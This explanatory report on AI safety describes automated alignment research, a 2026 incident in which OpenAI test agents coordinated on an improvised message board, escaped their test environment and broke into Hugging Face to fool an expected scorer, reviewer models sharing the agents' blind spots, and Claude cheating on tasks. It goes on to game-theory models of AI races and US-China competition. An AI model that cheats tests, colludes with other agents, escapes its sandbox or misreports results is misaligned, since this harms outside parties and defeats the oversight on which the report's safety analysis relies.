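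The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise methods. Together, the researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, only the agents could test and revise their ideas, and their result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but this compares the agents' best method with the average human proposal. The agents' method was only 20% better than the best human one. The difference in cost may matter more in practice, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

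Any plan for AI to align its successors needs weaker systems to improve stronger ones. Anthropic also tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These are good results for failures that someone already knows how to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, in which a model is trained with rewards for success. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 recorded sessions. An Anthropic study of earlier automated researchers had also found that they cheat in unexpected ways, and concluded that once AI can propose and run experiments,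 the main bottleneck is designing good tests.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why this approach may work less well on the harder parts of alignment. Much of the work has no clear score, so people have to judge it. Agents that learn to satisfy human reviewers will make most of their remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. AI mistakes may also look different from human ones, and some proposed solutions may depend on arguments that people can't evaluate. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so a developer could collect many studies that seem to show a system is safe, without realising that they share a flaw.

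### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and it ran each agent in an environment that it believed was isolated.

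Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test joined this message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to hundreds of others.

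The agents also reached the internet, and on 11 July about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July for reasons that METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

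METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how they would be scored, rather than to get the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out the correct flag for every task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI wasn't checking their records at all, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Most people had at first thought the agents wanted the answers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR's conclusion led the technology newsletter Platformer to correct its earlier account.

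METR's evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than its count of agents. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so it and OpenAI disagree mostly about emphasis.

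The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. In about 1,300 records, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent actually alerted one.

Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. METR notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving these agents, and Anthropic has disclosed that Claude cheated on research tasks by extracting hidden test answers and reporting only its best results.

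### Does the incident fit bounded misalignment?

The incident mostly fits Barak's definition. Nearly everything METR describes was an attempt to pass the test, by absurdly ambitious means, although OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents often looked for ways around automated checks, but they rarely considered how to deceive people, and then only weakly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Barak published his essay on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, so he did not invent the term to excuse the incident.

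"Bounded" describes a model's aims, not how much damage it could do. Barak himself warns that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful in high-stakes uses, including AI research.

The incident is a bigger problem for his argument about monitoring, in which he assumes that models with different instructions won't work together against their developer. The agents on the message board had different tasks and no instructions to cooperate, but began cooperating within hours. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, and wrote in their reasoning about helping "peers" or "the collective". OpenAI thinks this came from training in which models learned to work together through an official tool, and that the habit then spread to unofficial channels. A monitor with the same habit might go along with an agent that asked for its help, even if the monitor had no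 secret long-term goal.

OpenAI has some evidence that its monitors would still have worked. After the incident, it ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the attack. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. However, because this test used records, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewer or persuade it.

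METR's experience was less encouraging. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR saw no sign that the reviewers were lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts shared mistakes like these, which suggest that extra checkers of the same kind may add much less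 protection than independent ones would.

Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI improves, and in this case it grew. OpenAI reviewed the training that produced the research model and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common. Unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious, though not more frequent. The training process had sometimes rewarded improper shortcuts because they worked. Anthropic's study of whether safety improvements last did not include this stage of training.

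The behaviour also depended heavily on the model's instructions and setup. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for public products. This is less reassuring for research models, which often run inside companies without the same protections. METR's report can't show whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, because METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

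Technical safety work therefore seems to keep up best with problems that people already know how to measure. OpenAI built a test for this kind of attack only after the attack happened.

### Can people still rely on a model's reasoning?

Investigators could reconstruct the incident largely because the models write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI says the models were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. It estimates that the monitoring it now runs on this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July but mainly used it on internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. So the immediate failure was a lack of monitoring, which would be fairly easy to avoid next time.

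Models would be much harder to deal with if their reasoning no longer revealed what they were doing. *Have we already lost?* acknowledged in April that the honesty of written reasoning might not last. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating in its August study, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal them.

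The agents at OpenAI tried to disguise their actions but did not seem to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but it may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, so they have had no reason to hide it. If so, a company that started punishing suspicious reasoning might teach its models to conceal it, while believing it had made them safer.

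Even honest reasoning can become less useful when it is too long or unclear for people to follow. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and METR sometimes couldn't tell what a passage meant. People then have to rely on other models to interpret the reasoning, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

Safety tests face a similar problem, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass and still be dangerous. *Have we already lost?* accepts that this awareness is growing but finds it plausible that many test results carry over to real use. Barak expects testing for scheming to get harder as models learn more about their own situation. At OpenAI, awareness of the test made the agents behave worse. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym,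 which convinced them that there was a scorer they had to fool.

### Have the incidents worked as warning shots?

The Hugging Face attack was survivable, as a warning shot has to be. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, it required an emergency response but did no major damage to the company or its customers.

It also changed OpenAI's policies. The company stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It is extending its monitoring of reasoning to cover all work in which a model can use tools. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

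But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI had missed. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a message board and a run of the same test, which they decided not to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company fixed the weakness they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's alarm went off only when agents from a separate test got into the company's own computing systems.

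*What Makes a Warning Shot?* starts its list of warnings in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the essay argues that people ignored nearly all the warnings of the following nine months. The November case was deliberate misuse, so it was weaker evidence about misalignment than the July attack, in which nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

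Lawmakers have been slower to respond than OpenAI. California and New York have both passed laws that require AI developers to report certain safety incidents, but *We have been warned* says it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have been serious enough to qualify under either. It calls for a federal requirement with a much lower threshold, because reports of minor incidents would also show governments how well alignment is going. A threshold based on damage would miss much of this information. For example, the attack revealed a great deal about how agents behave in large groups, but it harmed Hugging Face relatively little, and only because of the target the agents chose. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows what a similar group would do to a bank, a hospital or a government agency.

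## Why would competition make AI more dangerous?

The usual explanation is that a careful developer can lose to a careless one, so competition pushes companies and states to take risks even though an AI catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose to its rival, set off a war, or lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but loss of control is new, and most formal models of AI races concentrate on it.

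### Why a leader cuts safety

Later work usually starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

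Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. Its AI would then work safely with probability s − Δ at best, and since success is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. If the laggard lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). So it holds back as long as:

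s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

Safety can't exceed 1, so the most the leader can afford is min(1, Δ/e), the same result that Armstrong and colleagues give. If the leader takes any more care than this, the laggard gains by overtaking it. For a lead of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
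| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

Doubling the enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the chance of disaster, even though the technology and the lead stay the same. Both teams in the example know the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, if the leader took full precautions, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the laggard could then get 0.8 by taking slightly fewer precautions and overtaking the leader, so the leader doesn't risk it.

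### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. When μ is close to zero, cutting safety is almost the only way to win, and nobody takes any precautions. With μ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

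| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. More surprisingly, knowing where they stand in the race can also lead teams to take more risks. A leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that it can't take many safety precautions without losing its lead. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, but it can be sure that doing so would make its AI more dangerous if it won.

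Both results have exceptions when teams know only their own capability. Adding teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. And when enmity and μ are both low, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 42% if they know both teams' capabilities and 73% if each knows only its own.

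In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare public models on the same benchmarks within days of a release, so today's race is probably closer to the case where information is public, which is more dangerous. But companies still know little about one another's unreleased models.

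### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The leader and the laggard are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the prisoner's dilemma to describe a view they reject, that powerful countries should try to reach AGI before their rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a trust dilemma is a better description. In a trust dilemma, a country wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. The two papers illustrate the games with these payoffs for one country:

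| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing while its rival holds back, so neither can trust the other's promise to hold back unless it can be enforced. In the trust dilemma, a country that raced alone would be much worse off, because it could still cause a war or a loss of control. It has no reason to cheat, but it may race out of fear that the other side will.

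How much a government must trust its rival before holding back depends on how bad the race is. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back in the trust dilemma is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9 (about 11%). If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement can work even if inspectors miss some violations, provided both governments understand how dangerous the race is. The payoffs are invented, so the 11% is only illustrative.

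After reviewing the risks of a race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1. Racing becomes less attractive, but the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma, since a country gets 4 from racing alone and only 3 from mutual restraint. To escape the dilemma, a country would have to believe that winning is worth less than it seems or that its own restraint makes its rival's more likely, and they argue for both claims.

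### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

It seems natural to expect that developers will slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is wrong when everyone shares the disaster. His model compares the payoff from deploying AGI first with the payoff from letting a rival deploy it first. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

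Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

Here p is the chance that the AGI is safe, V is its value, D is the harm a disaster would do to each player, and I is the cost of building the AGI. The disaster term is the same whether or not a player deploys first, so deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose p = 0.8, V = 30, D = 100 and I = 10. The leader expects to lose 6 (24 − 20 − 10), so a player with no rivals would abandon the project. But the follower expects to lose 20, so a player whose rival is about to deploy will deploy first. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. If D doubles to 200, the range widens to 12.5 to 62.5, so players race towards an expected loss in more cases.

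Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. He also finds that fear can speed up an AI race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it will deploy first however small the prize. By this reasoning, a warning shot that convinced everyone of the danger wouldn't slow the race unless governments responded by changing the incentives.

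*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. There is a 15% chance of disaster if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. In one version, equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance.

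The result depends on C, the cost of losing control of the AI relative to the value of winning safely. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, the formulas in the paper's appendix give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and each wants to do what the other does.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

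In the middle range, a more fearful state needs less confidence that its rival will pause before it is willing to pause too. At C = 2 it has to be 79% sure, and at C = 5 only 20%.

When one state is ahead, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If the leader would win 95% of the time when both states race, it does better by pausing even if it cares little about disaster. The laggard keeps racing unless C is above about 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%.

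The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different things happen when one player waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. In the other model, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely, and if both pause there is no risk at all. Tan's result changes if waiting also reduces the risk in his example. Suppose that when one player waits, the other can take its time, which raises the probability that its AGI is safe from 0.8 to 0.9. The player that waits now expects to lose only 10, so deploying first is worthwhile only if V is above 25. If D doubles, V has to be above 37.5, so a worse disaster once again deters the players from deploying first.

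Both assumptions could be true at different times. Tan describes the end of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy, and he treats the rival's acceleration as fixed. Earlier on, governments have more time to respond to each other. His discussion of monitoring fits this reading. Reliable evidence that a rival is years behind lets the leader put safety first, but evidence that the leader is about to finish could make the rival rush out an unsafe system. So an agreement to slow down is probably easier to reach and keep while both sides are still far from the finish.

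The more hopeful model also has weaknesses. In it, a state can pause and still win, so "pausing" is closer to developing superintelligence with perfect precautions than to banning it. If nobody knows how to take such precautions, mutual restraint is less safe than the model implies. The 15% risk comes from surveys that didn't ask about a race. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government would put C above 1.6.

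### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing is undermined by its own assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument. Advocates of an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational and understand this.

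Competition raises the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent, those countries would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it was finished. They might not attack if they didn't understand the danger, but then they wouldn't be racing either. Keeping the project secret could also prevent an attack, but such large data centres would be very hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies wouldn't solve the problem, since rivals who couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack.

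The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. AI that improved gradually would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would also leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans.

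This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but many governments may not. A government can compete for AI's ordinary economic and military benefits without believing that anyone will ever be able to disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, though they may also ignore the danger of losing control. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that seems harmless, but think it could happen if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

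Katzke and Futerman's case against racing depends on whether one side's restraint affects what the other side does, and the other two models differ on this question. In one of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, it will choose to build. Its choice changes only if its restraint would bring the chance of China going ahead below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think it could, since China would also prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

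### Does the winner take everything?

In all these models, the race is less dangerous if coming second is not a disaster. In the first example with two teams, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the thresholds for two equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Tan proposes a treaty under which the winner would share its gains. In his example with V = 30, a 40% share for the loser would eliminate the suicide region.

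There are good reasons to doubt that one developer would dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the lead, so the first company or country to reach a given capability may gain little if its rivals are close behind. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because a laggard can train on the outputs of the leader's model or steal the model itself. Turning better AI into military power also requires large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. The main reason to expect a decisive lead is recursive self-improvement, since a small lead could grow quickly if better AI produced better AI research.

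A close race can still be dangerous. In the two-team model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/e), so a smaller lead can cancel out the benefit of lower enmity. If both halve, the chance of disaster stays the same. Companies that are only weeks apart may have less to fear from losing, but they also have less time for precautions.

The models also end when somebody builds the first powerful system, but real competition would probably continue. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own. A careful winner would then have to stop a careless loser or hope nothing went wrong. This weakens the argument that responsible developers should race to build the first powerful system.

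### Does safety cost speed?

All of these models assume that safety slows development. Tan makes the assumption most directly, because in his model the chance that AGI is safe depends only on how long its developer waits. This assumption is reasonable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI models before the next one replaces it. Competition also makes many safety tests less useful, because finding that an AI model is dangerous helps only if the developer is willing to stop.

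But the trade-off can change. Advocates of racing argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and eventually to do some of the work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Chen and colleagues' study gives this some support, since its agents reduced known kinds of misalignment quickly and cheaply. If faster methods halved the time needed to reach a given level of safety, a lead of 0.2 would allow as much safety as a lead of 0.4 does now. At e = 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

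Cheap methods wouldn't remove the trade-off for problems that nobody can yet measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much of the necessary work isn't technical. Parliaments need time to write laws and rival governments need time to negotiate, and better models won't make either process twice as fast.

### What if someone punishes failure?

*Racing to the precipice* models teams that have no customers or regulators. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model and argued that AI systems must be at least somewhat safe to work in the real world. This is true of failures that users notice. A company that sells an unreliable coding agent will lose business, so competition can push it to fix the problem. But competition does less to reveal a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

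A penalty is easy to add to the two-team case. Suppose a team whose AI causes a disaster also loses f, on top of the harm that it shares with everyone else. Overtaking is now less attractive to the laggard, so the leader can afford a safety level of up to:

(Δ + f(1 + Δ)) / (e + f)

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity between the teams is 0.5, adding a penalty of 0.5 (half the value of winning) raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Halving the enmity would have the same effect.

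Nobody can sue a company after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system does no harm. To fully remove the incentive to race, the deposit would have to be twice what a global catastrophe would cost each player, which Tan accepts is impossible. A smaller deposit would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. But it needs an authority that can make developers pay. Governments can force companies to pay, but the United States and China would have to agree to bind themselves.

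## Are the United States and China racing to build AGI?

People who describe an AI race between the United States and China often claim that the two countries compete over AI, that both want to be first to AGI or superintelligence, and that whichever gets there first will dominate the other. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, saying that both countries consider AI one of their most important areas of strategic competition. The usual argument for racing depends on all three claims, but the evidence for the second and third is much weaker.

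### How far ahead is the United States?

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Such estimates normally measure how long a Chinese model takes to match an American one on benchmarks, so they share the weaknesses of benchmarks. They also compare models that the public can use, and American companies may be further ahead with models they have withheld from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

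Chinese models do well commercially. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Low prices partly explain their popularity, so it is weaker evidence of which country has the most capable AI.

China is still behind in making chips, and its AI companies have much less money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. American data centres also depend on many components from China, so each country could slow the other's construction.

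### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

The gap may be narrow partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This doesn't require the strong model's code or internal parameters. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that companies also use the method legitimately, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

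On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale without permission. AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that this has gone on since at least late 2024 and has targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly sent requests by several routes and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories, and says such operations can involve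 fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is true but doesn't answer the main complaint, which is about unauthorised access. But the accusers are a rival government and the accused companies' competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress comes from copying.

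Whether the two countries are racing matters for any plan to slow AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, Chinese companies might catch up if American companies slowed down, but they wouldn't overtake them, because they would soon run out of better models to copy. Bessent probably exaggerates, since a company can add its own research to what it copies.

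### Is either government aiming at AGI?

The Chinese government's public plans treat AI mainly as a way to strengthen the economy. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed Washington. However, Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, concentrates on getting industries to use AI and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

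China's actions mostly fit these plans. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in a central project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. It has also avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States was willing to sell, to develop China's own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and was desperate to build it first would probably have taken the chips.

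The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although their companies spend far less on it than their American competitors. Chinese researchers also disagree more than American researchers do about how to build it. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI will need a body to interact with the physical world.

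This evidence has limits. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't obviously behave, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and a secret programme might leave few public signs. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The sources are also less independent than they look, because Rendall and colleagues and *Against racing to AGI* both rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, and Transformer based much of its article on a paper he co-wrote. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), by contrast, sees two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers. He could be right about the superpowers even if China isn't aiming at AGI, since countries can also race for economic and military advantage.

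The American government has no consistent goal either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his 2025 AI Action Plan calls for "global dominance". But his adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Official uses of the word "superintelligence" don't show whether the government is pursuing AGI, because it now also calls advanced chips "Super Intelligence semiconductors".

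### Who promoted the idea of a race?

American technology companies have warned about Chinese AI since at least 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

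Defence contractors used the same rivalry to argue for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into warfare would win. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Later, in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

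Companies also cite the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips so that authoritarian countries can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants looser controls and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

All these companies stood to gain from what they recommended. Anthropic's preferred controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar building programme to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. These financial interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't make them false, and Transformer accepts that some of the people making them are sincere.

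Talk of a race can also help create one. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said its opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one anecdote, but it matches what critics of the race story would expect.

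### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI first. Such a country avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. They think the case for racing depends on four assumptions:

1. AGI is possible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
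3. National security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

They first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. AGI could be misaligned and take over, or it could obey someone with terrible aims. Fear of a rival's AGI could start a war. Rapid changes could destabilise one institution after another until society collapsed, or competition could push people to gradually hand over power to AI. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of a misaligned takeover. Many of these disasters could happen years after the first AGI, so the winner of the race would still not be safe.

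Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the second assumption, since a country with only a short lead may gain little. Theft would make a long lead hard to keep. People generally rate AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most capable state attackers. An intelligence explosion could create a long lead very quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage.

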